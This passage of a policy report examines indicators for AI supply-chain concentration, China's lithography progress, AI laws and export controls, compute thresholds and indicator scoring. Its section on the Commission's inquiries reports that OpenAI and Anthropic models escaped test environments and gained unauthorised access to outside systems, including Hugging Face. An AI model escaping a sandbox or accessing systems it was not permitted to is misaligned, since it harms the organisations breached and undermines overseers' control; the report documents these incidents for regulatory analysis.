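so the cost rises in proportion to the input's share. A manufacturer that can switch to something else pays less than this. Suppose an input makes up 0.1 percent of a chip's cost. If its price triples, the chip costs only 0.2 percent more. If the input makes up 40 percent of the cost, the same increase adds 80 percent. But if a manufacturer can't get an essential input at all, it can't make the chip, however small the input's share.

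Gallium is a negligible part of a chip's cost, so Akimitsu concludes that its concentrated supply threatens the industry through shortages rather than higher prices. High-bandwidth memory is a much larger part of an AI chip's cost, so its three makers could harm the industry through either shortages or higher prices.

China has changed its restrictions on gallium exports several times in about three years. It began requiring export licences in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in December 2024, after which the price outside China rose sharply. In November 2025 it suspended the ban for a year, and People's Daily's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reports that the suspension now runs until 27 January 2027. A separate ban on sales to American military users stayed in force throughout, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension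 of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

The ban also did less visible damage to AI than an index of 9,804 might suggest. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, even though the ban was in force for most of that year. One likely reason is that most AI chips come from Taiwan, which the ban did not cover. American buyers may also have had stockpiles or found other supply routes. The episode shows that China was willing to use its position, but it does not show what would happen if China cut off every chipmaking country at once.

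China's position comes from low prices rather than geology. Refiners recover gallium as a by-product of making alumina, the raw material for aluminium, and producers in Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped making it when cheaper Chinese gallium appeared. Akimitsu finds that for other minerals too, ore is less geographically concentrated than mining, and mining less than refining.

| Mineral | HHI of reserves | HHI of mining | HHI of refining or processing |
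|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 745 | 1,206 | 2,584 |
| Graphite | 1,833 | 6,114 | 8,649 |
| Cobalt | 2,815 | 5,562 | 6,241 |
| Rare earths | 3,394 | 5,054 | 8,100 |

Other countries could build their own capacity, though a new mine takes a decade or more from discovery to first production. Gallium should be quicker because existing alumina plants only need extra recovery equipment. Akimitsu cites an assessment that existing bauxite and zinc processing could supply five times today's output. Since 2023, companies have announced recovery projects in at least six countries. If these projects succeed, the concentration index will fall because China used its leverage, but the fall will come several years too late to serve as a warning.

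### How quickly the chain has changed

Around 2001, more than twenty companies could make logic chips with the most advanced technology of the day. Two decades later, only TSMC, Samsung and Intel were still competing at that level. Each generation of factory cost more than the last, so companies dropped out one by one. AMD spun off its factories in 2009 and IBM handed over its own in 2015. GlobalFoundries, which had taken over both companies' factories, stopped developing 7-nanometre chips in 2018. Observers could see years ahead that rising costs were reducing the number of competitors, but few expected TSMC to overtake Intel, the long-standing technical leader, in the late 2010s.

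Nikon and Canon of Japan led lithography in the 1980s and for much of the 1990s. Nikon supplied the first research machine that used deep ultraviolet (DUV) light in 1988, and ASML sold its first commercial one in 1991. In 2004 ASML shipped its first immersion machine, which sharpens the image by putting a layer of very pure water between the lens and the wafer. By 2024 ASML had 98.7 percent of the market for immersion machines and Nikon had the rest, according to data that the AI Futures Project cites.

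EUV took even longer. An industry consortium began commercial development in 1997, and ASML joined in 1999. ASML shipped demonstration machines from 2006 and a full prototype in 2010, but chipmakers only began using EUV commercially in 2019. The AI Futures Project attributes ASML's success to its ability to make machines that worked reliably at scale, which Nikon and Canon struggled to do. TSMC, Intel and Samsung also invested in ASML in 2012, which helped it survive more than a decade of expensive development. Their investments gave outsiders a strong hint about the likely winner seven years before EUV went into commercial use.

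The memory industry consolidated in a similar way, but with more sudden exits. About twenty companies made DRAM, the main type of computer memory, in the mid-1990s, and three now make nearly all of it. Price slumps bankrupted Germany's Qimonda in 2009 and Japan's Elpida in 2012. Samsung was the largest DRAM maker from the early 1990s until early 2025, when SK Hynix overtook it because SK Hynix led in high-bandwidth memory.

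In lithography, logic and memory, high concentration has lasted much longer than any one company's lead. Since 1992 each has had about one change of leader, or three changes in roughly 100 years of combined history. That is about a 3 percent chance of a change each year, which compounds to 53 percent over 25 years, well above the 25 percent limit that Tetlock and colleagues set for slow variables. Three cases picked with hindsight can't give a precise rate, but they suggest it is safer to forecast that a few companies will dominate each step in 2050 than to forecast that the leaders will be ASML, TSMC and SK Hynix.

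Mining has been less steady. Between 2020 and 2025, the index for rare-earth production rose from 3,768 to 5,054, while tungsten's fell from 7,134 to 6,242.

### China's lithography machines

No EUV machine has entered China, because the Dutch government has blocked sales since 2019. Chinese chipmakers rely on immersion machines instead. They can make 7-nanometre chips by printing each layer in several passes. TSMC introduced that generation in 2018 and is now making 2-nanometre chips.

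In July 2026, The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) reported, citing a source, that the state-backed Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group had started producing immersion machines. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reports that the company has delivered the first five, which chip factories are now testing. ChinaTechNews's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) puts planned output at about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, compared with 130 from ASML in 2026. Some critical parts still come from Japan.

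ASML plans to expand its capacity for immersion lithography machines by 30 percent in 2027. If ASML and China both meet their plans, China will make about 11 percent of that year's machines. The market's concentration index would then fall from about 9,700 in 2024 to roughly 8,100, although the 2024 figure may measure revenue rather than machines. A fall that large in three years would be unusually fast for this industry.

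The AI Futures Project's forecast, published a month earlier, gave observers partial warning. It named two major Chinese lithography companies, but not Aishengna. *China's DUV shock* (Li, 2026) reports that Aishengna was founded in August 2023 and has about $1 billion in registered capital. But the forecast mentioned that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, was testing a Chinese immersion machine and that mass production might begin as early as 2027. Investors still seem to have been surprised, since ASML's shares fell more than 7 percent in a day.

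The AI Futures Project predicted when Chinese machines would make 7-nanometre chips commercially on a large scale. It started from the date when China reached one milestone and added the time ASML and its customers had needed to get from that milestone to a later one. Five machines under test are far from large-scale commercial production, though *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* treats the news as an embarrassment for the forecast.

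| Milestone | Starting point in China | Time ASML and its customers needed | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm with immersion | First lithography company founded, 2002 | 30 years | 2032 |
| 7 nm with immersion | First simple DUV machine, 2011 | 27 years | 2038 |
| 7 nm with immersion | Immersion prototype, 2025 | 8 to 11 years | 2033–2036 |
| 5 nm with EUV | National plan, 2015 | 23 years | 2038 |
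| 5 nm with EUV | Serious development, 2021 | 23 years | 2044 |
| 5 nm with EUV | EUV prototype, 2025 | 12 to 14 years | 2037–2039 |

All six forecasts depend on the history of one company, ASML. China could be faster than ASML was because its engineers know which approach worked, can take apart ASML's older machines, and have recruited former ASML staff. It could be slower because its suppliers and chipmakers have less experience than those ASML worked with.

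China's EUV prototype contains parts from older ASML machines, according to Semafor's *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025). It can generate EUV light but had made no working chips when Reuters revealed it in December 2025. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, still reported no chips from it in August 2026. The official target for chips is 2028, though Reuters' sources considered 2030 more realistic, according to Asia Times. In October 2026, a Shanghai start-up showed a prototype EUV light source and said mass production was three to five years away, according to InternetUA's *Китай ще на крок ближче до чипової незалежності* (2026).

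Analysts at the bank UBS instead compared patents for light sources and lasers. They concluded that China is about where ASML was in 2004, according to TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*. They expect China to mass-produce immersion machines in two to five years but not to have a viable EUV machine within a decade. Both methods suggest that ASML's EUV monopoly will last into the second half of the 2030s, but that its hold on immersion machines is much less secure.

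The AI Futures Project recommends tracking the number of Chinese machines that chipmakers use in production and largely ignoring announcements of breakthroughs. This number would also be a better indicator than ASML's market share, which will stay near 100 percent until late in any shift to Chinese machines.

### Factories outside Taiwan

TSMC announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024, so observers had more than four years' notice. In October 2025, Nvidia and TSMC presented the first wafer of Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips made at the site. An indicator that tracked only where processors are made would have shown American dependence on Taiwan falling, even though the chips at that point still had to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging. Intel also began volume production with its most advanced process in Arizona in 2025, which gives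 the United States a possible second source of advanced chips if outside customers adopt the process.

### Counting relationships instead of market shares

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, released in November 2026, looks at business relationships across the whole industry. Its software searches Google month by month for news about 36 model developers, and a language model extracts the relationships mentioned in each article. The filtered data cover 4,520 organisations. The researchers tried to verify 50 relationships by hand. They found 45 fully correct and one with the wrong status, and could not verify the other four.

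The paper divides the period from December 2022 to June 2026 into three-month intervals and finds that the number of participants grew steadily. The share of relationships held by the top tenth of organisations fell in 2023 and then rose. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all organisations have equally many relationships and close to 1 if one organisation has nearly all of them, did the same. The paper concludes from these two measures of inequality that concentration rose.

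But the effective number of organisations also rose, which means that concentration as measured by the HHI fell. The paper mistakenly counts this as further evidence of rising concentration. The Gini coefficient and the HHI can move in opposite directions when many small organisations join. Suppose five companies have 20 relationships each, and 95 small firms with one relationship each then join. The Gini coefficient rises from 0 to 0.46 because the organisations are now very unequal, while the effective number rises from 5 to 18 because the original five no longer have all the relationships. The evidence therefore supports growing inequality between large and small participants, but not a growing share for the few largest.

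The data don't measure how much anyone depends on a relationship. A small software deal counts as much as a contract for a million chips, and a relationship counts again in every month that the press reports it. Microsoft and OpenAI, for example, are linked in all 48 months. In the hardware network, Nvidia has 165 links to organisations outside its own cluster and TSMC has 27, fewer than Intel's 30. ASML is not in the top ten. A count of links would therefore fail to identify TSMC and ASML as the two companies whose loss would probably do the most damage. A measure that accounts for the direction of supply does better, ranking TSMC as the supplier furthest upstream. But the searches start from model developers and mostly find English-language sources, so they cover distant suppliers poorly.

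### What concentration predicts about disruption

Supply concentration helps predict how bad a disruption would be, but not when one will happen. Suppose each supplier of an input has a 2 percent chance every year of shutting down for the whole year. If there is only one supplier, buyers have a 2 percent chance of losing everything. With four equal, independent suppliers, the chance that at least one shuts down rises to almost 8 percent, but usually only a quarter of the supply is lost. Concentration therefore makes disruptions rarer but much worse, while the average loss stays at 2 percent of supply.

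Research on other industries supports the link with severity. Akimitsu cites a study by Jean-Noël Barrot and Julien Sauvagnat, who found that natural disasters affecting suppliers caused large losses for their customers, especially when the input was specialised and hard to replace. Almost every input in the AI chip supply chain is similarly specialised and hard to replace.

However, the same event can often disrupt several suppliers. A war or blockade in Korea could stop both SK Hynix and Samsung, which together make nearly 80 percent of high-bandwidth memory. A war or blockade around Taiwan could halt both most leading-edge fabrication and most advanced packaging. Separate indices for each step don't reveal this shared risk, so an indicator of disruption should also record where each step takes place.

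The steps also differ in how quickly losing them would reduce the supply of AI chips. If TSMC's factories stopped, deliveries of new AI chips would stop within months. If ASML stopped shipping machines, TSMC could keep making chips with the machines it already has, although it would eventually need parts and servicing. Existing data centres would keep running in both cases. But most of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 was less than a year old, so even a one-year interruption would leave developers with far less compute than they had planned for.

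### What concentration predicts about monitoring

Because the supply chain is concentrated, governments would need to inspect only a few places to track AI chips. Akimitsu cites an argument by Girish Sastry and colleagues that computing power is unusually easy to govern because officials can detect it, count it and deny access to it, and because few companies produce it. For example, a register of finished chips at TSMC's packaging plants would cover most of the world's new AI chips. Barnett's proposed ban would need this kind of tracking from the factory.

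The best place to monitor depends on more than the concentration index. Packaging is more useful to monitor than gallium, even though gallium scores higher on the index, because nearly every advanced AI chip passes through packaging as a separate, countable object. Officials would learn almost nothing about AI from counting gallium shipments, since manufacturers use small amounts of gallium in many other products. The supplier's government also has to cooperate. ASML's monopoly has helped Western governments limit China's chipmaking since 2019 because the Netherlands agreed to block sales.

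Nobody has tested whether supply concentration predicts successful monitoring, because no government runs a complete register of AI chips. Such a register would miss chips that buyers already own and any that SMIC makes in China. For now, SMIC's most advanced production depends on ASML's machines, which gives the Dutch government some influence over how fast that production can expand. That influence will shrink once Chinese immersion machines work reliably in SMIC's factories, even if ASML still sells most of the world's lithography machines.

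## Laws and regulatory regimes

ASML's monopoly gives the Dutch government influence over Chinese chipmaking only because Dutch officials can legally refuse export licences. Other structural indicators also depend on law. Officials who know where the chips are and who uses them still need powers, staff and rules before they can restrain anyone. Major laws take years to pass, but some AI rules have been short-lived. The US government issued a worldwide licensing rule for AI chips in January 2025 and announced four months later that it would not enforce it.

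### Four layers of a regime

A regulatory regime consists of a jurisdiction's binding rules on AI, the bodies that enforce them, and the powers those bodies have. These parts can change at different speeds, so an analyst should record them separately.

| Layer | What to record | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | The statute or treaty that lets a body make rules, and court rulings on its limits | Statute books, judgments |
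| Institutions | The responsible body, its staff, budget and technical skills | Budgets, replies to parliamentary questions |
| Rule text | Dates of proposal, adoption, entry into force, first application, amendment and repeal | The US Federal Register, the EU's Official Journal |
| Enforcement | Information requests, inspections, formal proceedings, refused licences, fines | Agency announcements, company filings, press reports |

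A regulatory institution can outlast the rules it was created alongside, so an analyst who tracks only one of the two can misjudge how much a regime has changed. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 operations and share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, but the AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had set up days after the order, survived. The department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and it was still signing testing agreements with developers in 2026.

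Enforcement can also change while the published rules stay the same. In April 2025 the Commerce Department told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, which effectively stopped sales. By August the department was granting licences in return for 15 percent of the revenue. Neither decision required a new regulation, so an analyst would have had to learn of both from company filings and news reports.

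Even official dates need checking. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) gives 29 May as the date the EU's 2026 amendment was adopted, while the law firm Garrigues gives 29 June as the date of the Council's final adoption. The later date is more plausible because, according to Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the European Parliament voted in June.

### A dated record

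The table lists the main rules as they stood in early December 2026. The last column shows the time from when each rule became law (or, for the diffusion rule, was announced) until the government revoked it or stopped enforcing it.

| Rule | Who made it | Became law | Status | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls on China | US Commerce Department | 7 October 2022 | In force, often revised | 50 months so far |
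| Interim measures on generative AI | Seven Chinese agencies | 15 August 2023 | Apparently in force | 40 months so far |
| Executive Order 14110 | US president | 30 October 2023 | Ended 20 January 2025 | 15 months |
| AI Act | EU Parliament and Council | 1 August 2024 | In force, amended July 2026 | 28 months so far |
| AI Diffusion Rule | US Commerce Department | January 2025 | Unenforced from May 2025, mostly rescinded 19 November 2026 | 4 months |
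| SB 53 | California | 29 September 2025 | In force since 1 January 2026 | 14 months so far |
| RAISE Act | New York | December 2025 | Due to take effect 1 January 2027 | 12 months so far |
| Remote-access rule | US Commerce Department | 19 November 2026 | In force, open for comment | Under 3 weeks so far |

The AI Diffusion Rule would have divided countries into tiers with different licensing requirements and controlled exports of some models' trained parameters. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) recounts how industry and allied governments objected and the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would replace the rule. The administration did not formally rescind most of it until November 2026. The rule therefore stayed on the books for 22 months, although the government had stopped supporting it after four, and companies spent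 the other 18 unsure which parts still applied.

The November 2026 rule addresses a gap in the older controls, which stopped Chinese companies from buying the best chips but not from renting them in other countries. Exporters now need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also requires licences for many chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Data centres that already provide that much compute to Chinese customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. The government filed the rule on 16 November and it took effect three days later, with public comments accepted until January. The Commerce Department bureau BIS issued the rule but says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it (BIS, 2026).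 Analysts forecasting export controls may therefore need to consider the views of agencies other than the one that issues them.

The EU has kept its AI Act but delayed some of its requirements. The Act was due to impose duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring and policing, from 2 August 2026. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed those duties to 2 December 2027. It also delayed the duties for AI in products such as medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028. But the amendment tightened regulation too, by banning AI tools for making non-consensual sexual images and widening the powers of the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

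California's governor signed SB 53 exactly a year after he vetoed a stricter bill. The law makes large frontier developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties. Members of Congress have repeatedly tried to override such laws. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes another attempt in June 2026 by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. Their 269-page draft combined a three-year override with twice-yearly audits of leading developers, and House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). According to Stan's *Senate AI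 bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), a Senate draft reported in September would also override state laws but let the federal government block unsafe models. None of these proposals has become law.

China has regulated AI mainly through agency measures rather than statutes. Its internet regulator published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023, and seven agencies issued the final version in July, after softening several requirements and exempting systems that companies don't offer to the public. The measures took effect in August. They are still titled "interim", but no replacement appears to have followed. Later measures added further requirements, including a duty from September 2025 to label AI-generated content.

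### Veto players

In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis offers an explanation of why some policies last. A veto player is a person or body that has to agree before a policy can change. An American president can revoke an executive order alone, but repealing a federal statute normally requires the agreement of the House, the Senate and the president.

Suppose a policy's strictness runs from 0 to 10 and each veto player accepts any change that brings it closer to their ideal. The policy is now at 6. A president whose ideal is 2 could move it to 2 alone. If the Senate also has to agree and its ideal is 5, it will accept anything between 4 and 6, so the president can get the policy down only to 4. If the Senate's ideal is 7, nothing can change, because the president would reject any increase and the Senate would reject any decrease. Adding a third veto player with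 an ideal of 4 would then make no difference.

The number of veto players is a poor guide to a policy's stability unless their preferences are also known. Policies are most stable when veto players disagree and the current policy lies between the ones they prefer. In a 1999 study of labour laws in fifteen Western European countries, Tsebelis found that governments whose parties were further apart ideologically passed fewer significant laws. The theory describes how easily a policy can change, but not whether anyone wants to change it. A single ruler with steady preferences can keep the same rule for decades, which may be why China's interim measures have lasted.

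### Do statutes outlast executive acts?

The record so far weakly supports the prediction that statutes last longer than executive acts. The four American executive acts in the table had a combined life of about 5.8 years, and two of them ended. The three statutes have a combined life of about 4.5 years, and none has ended. If statutes ended at the same rate as those executive acts, there would still be a 21 percent chance of seeing no endings in 4.5 years. If China's measures count as executive acts too, the chance rises to 37 percent. The two endings are also closer to one event than two, since both followed the same change of president.

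Presidents' preferences explain a rule's survival better than its type does. Presidents of both parties wanted to limit China's access to advanced chips, and the oldest rule in the table is an executive act that any of them could have ended with little help. They disagreed about the diffusion rule and Executive Order 14110, and neither survived. Morrison Foerster describes export policy since 2022 as an expansion "in fits and starts". A forecaster in 2022 would have been right to predict that controls would generally tighten, but would have done badly at predicting what any particular rule would require two years later.

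The AI Act also shows how quickly several veto players can act when they agree. The original law took 39 months from the Commission's proposal to entry into force. The amendment took eight, although it needed the same institutions. One reason for the speed is that, without it, the high-risk duties would have begun on 2 August whether or not companies had the technical standards they needed to comply. A law with a built-in timetable gives its opponents a chance to seek a delay before each deadline, so forecasters have reason to be less confident in its future dates than in its survival.

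Disagreement in Congress has protected the state laws. A federal override needs approval from most of the same veto players as any other federal statute, and supporters of weak and strong national rules have blocked each other's versions. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the November midterms, in which Democrats won both chambers, but thinks a federal standard has become possible. Such a law could override both SB 53 and the RAISE Act, so an analyst should not treat their chances of survival as independent.

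### How compute thresholds drift

Several AI laws apply only to models trained with more than a fixed amount of compute. California's threshold is 10^26 operations, as in Executive Order 14110, while the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 poses "systemic risk". *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) gives the main argument for this approach. Governments would prefer to regulate dangerous capabilities directly, but developers often discover those capabilities only after training, whereas they know roughly how much compute a run will use before it starts. A high threshold also spares small developers.

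A fixed compute threshold in law covers more training runs as frontier runs grow. But algorithms also improve, so developers need less compute for a given capability, and models with that capability can fall below the threshold. The table starts from October 2023, when the largest known model, GPT-4, had taken about 2 × 10^25 operations to train. It assumes that the largest run grows fivefold a year and that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the low end of the range Barnett cites.

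| Years after October 2023 | Largest training run | Compute needed to match a 10^26 model from 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 × 10^25 | 10^26 |
| 2 | 5 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 5 | 6 × 10^28 | 4 × 10^23 |

At first the threshold was five times the size of the largest training run, so it covered no existing model. After five years it would be about 1/600 of the largest run and would probably cover many ordinary models. By then, a developer could also match the model that originally worried lawmakers with 1/243 of the compute that model used, which is far below the threshold. The law would therefore cover too many developers if its aim were to supervise only the frontier, and too few if its aim were to control a fixed dangerous capability.

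Belfield writes that governments intended the threshold to rise over time so that it affects only a few systems. On the assumptions in the table, they would have to multiply it by five every year to keep up with the frontier, or divide it by three every year to keep covering the same capability. After five years the two thresholds would differ by a factor of about 760,000. Lawmakers have to choose which purpose the threshold serves, or use something else for the other. Belfield acknowledges that the case for compute-based rules weakens if algorithms improve significantly or developers learn to spread training across many sites.

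The new export rule has a similar limit for remote access, which applies above 12 million units of total processing performance (a chip's peak speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation). An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. At 30 percent of peak speed, those chips could perform about 2 × 10^24 operations in 100 days, half as many as DeepSeek used to train R1. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, in three years the same chips will do work that would take about 20,000 H100s with today's methods.

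Analysts should record who can change a compute threshold as well as the number. The Commission can amend the EU's threshold unless the Parliament or Council objects, and it can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. California's technology department must recommend updates to the state's definitions each year from 2027, but the legislature would have to pass them. On the veto-player account, California's number is more likely to stay fixed as AI changes, so the law's effect is more likely to drift.

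### What a regime's existence predicts

A law is useful as an indicator if it helps predict what companies and officials will do. Disclosure is the easiest behaviour to check. Most companies that build frontier models publish safety frameworks, and both California and the EU now require the largest ones to document how they manage risk. But Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025, before California's duty began, so the law partly turned existing practice into an obligation. A better test would be whether developers that had published nothing start to publish once a law requires it, and whether those that already had a framework weaken it less often.

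Incident reports are harder to interpret, because their number depends on both how many incidents occur and what share of them companies report. Suppose developers have ten serious incidents a year and report two. A new law raises the reporting rate to 80 percent and makes developers more careful, and incidents fall to five. Officials then receive four reports, twice as many as before, although incidents have halved. California's emergency services office must publish combined, anonymous figures from 2027, and for the first few years these will probably reflect changes in reporting more than changes in safety.

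The maximum fine is a poor guide to the likely penalty. The AI Act's limit for developers of general-purpose models is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini 2026). California's limit is $1 million per violation, which Anthropic took in as revenue about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The EU's maximum is much more threatening, but only if companies think the Commission might impose a fine close to it.

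Enforcement of other EU laws gives some idea of what to expect. Centre for Future Generations' *Enforcement spotlight* (2025) notes that the Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million in 2025 under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large online platforms. Apple's fine was less than 2 percent of the maximum allowed. Both fines came 13 months after the Commission opened formal proceedings. The Commission took almost two years to issue its first fine under the Digital Services Act, which covers harmful online content, against the social network X.

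### The Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The European Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026 and almost immediately faced their first test, over incidents at two AI developers. OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations.

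Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office judged the documents insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). It then sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in October that the first requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The Commission later asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). More than three months after its powers began, the Commission apparently still did not have a full count of the incidents.

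On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. The Commission said it had so far only requested information and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). If it opens proceedings in December and they take as long as the earlier cases against Apple, Meta and X, a first fine would come in 2028. At METR's latest growth rate of roughly tenfold a year, models' time horizons would grow 12-fold to 100-fold during the case.

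The case may also fail on legal grounds. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a model's release, and both incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers conclude that the incidents fall outside the Act. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could instead treat them as evidence that the companies had failed to assess their risks properly. If the exemption covers such tests, the Act will have little force when an untested model is most likely to surprise its developer, and a count of laws in force would greatly overstate how much of AI development those laws cover.

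An analyst can score enforcement by the furthest stage it has reached, starting with requests for information and moving through access to models, formal proceedings and corrective orders to fines. In early December, the AI Act's first publicly known cases were at the request stage. That is normal four months into enforcement, so it is weak evidence that the Act won't work. It would be stronger evidence if they were still at that stage at the end of 2027.

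### Rules and capacity

Critics argue that rules have little effect if officials cannot enforce them. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation that describes the AI Act as a cautionary tale and blames limited staff, limited money and fears about Europe's competitiveness. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the Commission president's party, said the Commission's working methods were unsuited to such a fast-changing technology. The AI Office has more than 140 employees, of whom just over 40 work in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Three nonprofits wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and that the EU needs people who can check claims about compute use and test results.

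The clearest evidence for this view is that weak capacity has already changed the law. In May 2023, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write technical standards for high-risk systems. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard only in October 2026. European Parliament Research notes that the delay was one of the official reasons for postponing the high-risk duties. Someone who had tracked progress on the standards during 2025 could have predicted the postponement better than someone who read the Act. Raposo draws a different lesson, that the duties were excessive and the EU delayed them instead of fixing them, but on that account too the missing standards were a warning of the postponement.

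AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026) reports the Commission's reply that the Act is strong enough because it forces companies to assess and reduce risks under threat of large fines or bans. A better argument for the Act is that officials can hire experts within a year, while new legal authority may take several, so a weak agency with a law to enforce is easier to fix than an expert agency without one. Most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, and the unit has roughly eight people for each of the about five frontier developers it supervises. The Hugging Face inquiry also gives the Commission's reply some support. The companies' voluntary disclosures left questions unanswered, and the AI Office could demand answers only because the Act had given it that power.

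The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is a partial comparison for the EU's AI Office, because it tests models under agreements with developers and has no general power to compel them. If it got access to unreleased models earlier than the AI Office did, that would suggest that expertise and good relations matter more than formal powers. If developers withdrew after an unfavourable test, that would suggest that formal powers matter more. Researchers could record how long before release each body gets access and how often developers refuse it.

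## Combining indicators and noticing when one has moved

An analyst who followed every measure described so far would have dozens of series, many of them about the same few companies and data centres. Economists faced a similar problem with business cycles, the alternating expansions and recessions of an economy. In 1938 the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research institute, reviewed nearly 500 series and picked the 21 it trusted most to signal a recovery. It has revised the list several times since, because new data appeared and the economy changed.

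### Criteria for choosing indicators

For the 1966 revision, *An Explicit Scoring System for Business Cycle Indicators* (Moore and Shiskin, 1967) scored about 120 series from 0 to 100 on six criteria. The last column of the table adapts these criteria to slow AI variables.

| Criterion | Weight | Question about an economic series | Question about a slow AI variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic significance | 20% | Does it measure something with a key role in business cycles? | Is there a good reason to expect a link with a target outcome? |
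| Statistical adequacy | 20% | Are the data sound and comparable over time? | The same |
| Conformity | 20% | Has it risen in expansions and fallen in recessions? | How much do forecasters expect to learn from a change (its VOI)? |
| Timing | 20% | Does it turn consistently before, with or after the economy? | Would a change show up early enough for someone to act? |
| Currency | 10% | Do the figures come out promptly? | Is there a new figure at least once a year? |
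| Smoothness | 10% | Does a change of direction usually mean a new phase? | Are real changes larger than measurement errors? |

New orders for durable goods, one of the best series, scored 75, 72, 88, 84, 80 and 60 on the six criteria, in that order, for a weighted average of 78.

Conformity is the hardest criterion to carry over to AI. Most of its points depend on P, the probability that a series unrelated to the business cycle would match the cycle equally well by luck. The scoring rules in Moore and Shiskin's *Appendix A* (1967) award 300 × (0.2 − P) points, up to 60. New orders had matched nine expansions and nine contractions, so P was tiny and the series got all 60. If an unrelated series has an even chance of matching each phase, two matches in a row give a P of 0.25 and no points, and three give 22.5 points. AI has at most one such episode, the 2023 surge in chip sales followed by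 faster capability growth. Conformity and timing make up 40 percent of the economists' score, and for AI that part has to come from forecasters' judgment.

Losing the historical record matters because that record exposed useless series. Moore and Shiskin tested their system on a series built from random numbers. The series scored 60 points for smoothness, the same as new orders, but zero for conformity in all four trials and zero for timing in three. Without those two criteria, an analyst could easily accept an AI series that is smooth, prompt and well documented but unrelated to any outcome.

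Under Moore and Shiskin's suggested test for smoothness, early figures are good enough to use if later revisions are smaller, on average, than the usual change in the underlying trend. The five largest chip owners' share of AI compute rose by about four percentage points a year between early 2024 and the end of 2025, and the one known correction to the data changed the share by about three points. On this limited evidence, yearly changes in the share narrowly pass the test, but quarterly changes, which are about one point, fail it.

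### Why a second indicator can add nothing

A series with a high score may still not belong in a small set. Moore and Shiskin's *Introduction and Summary* (1967) has a full list of 88 series and a short list of 25 that overlap little with one another. Some high-scoring series appear on neither list because they would have added too little.

Suppose a forecaster gives a harmful outcome a 10 percent chance and can watch three indicators, each equally likely to be high or low. High chip sales would raise the forecast to 15 percent, and low sales would lower it to 5 percent. Data-centre electricity use matches chip sales 95 percent of the time, because both depend on how much cloud companies build, and is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. The number of inspectors at AI regulators is unrelated to this construction. Few inspectors would multiply the risk by 1.4, and many would multiply it by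 0.6.

| What the forecaster learns | Possible new forecasts | Percentage of maximum VOI |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | 15% or 5% | 4.5% |
| Electricity use | 14.5% or 5.5% | 3.6% |
| Number of inspectors | 14% or 6% | 2.8% |
| Chip sales and electricity use | 15% or 5% | 4.5% |
| Chip sales and number of inspectors | 21%, 9%, 7% or 3% | 7.3% |

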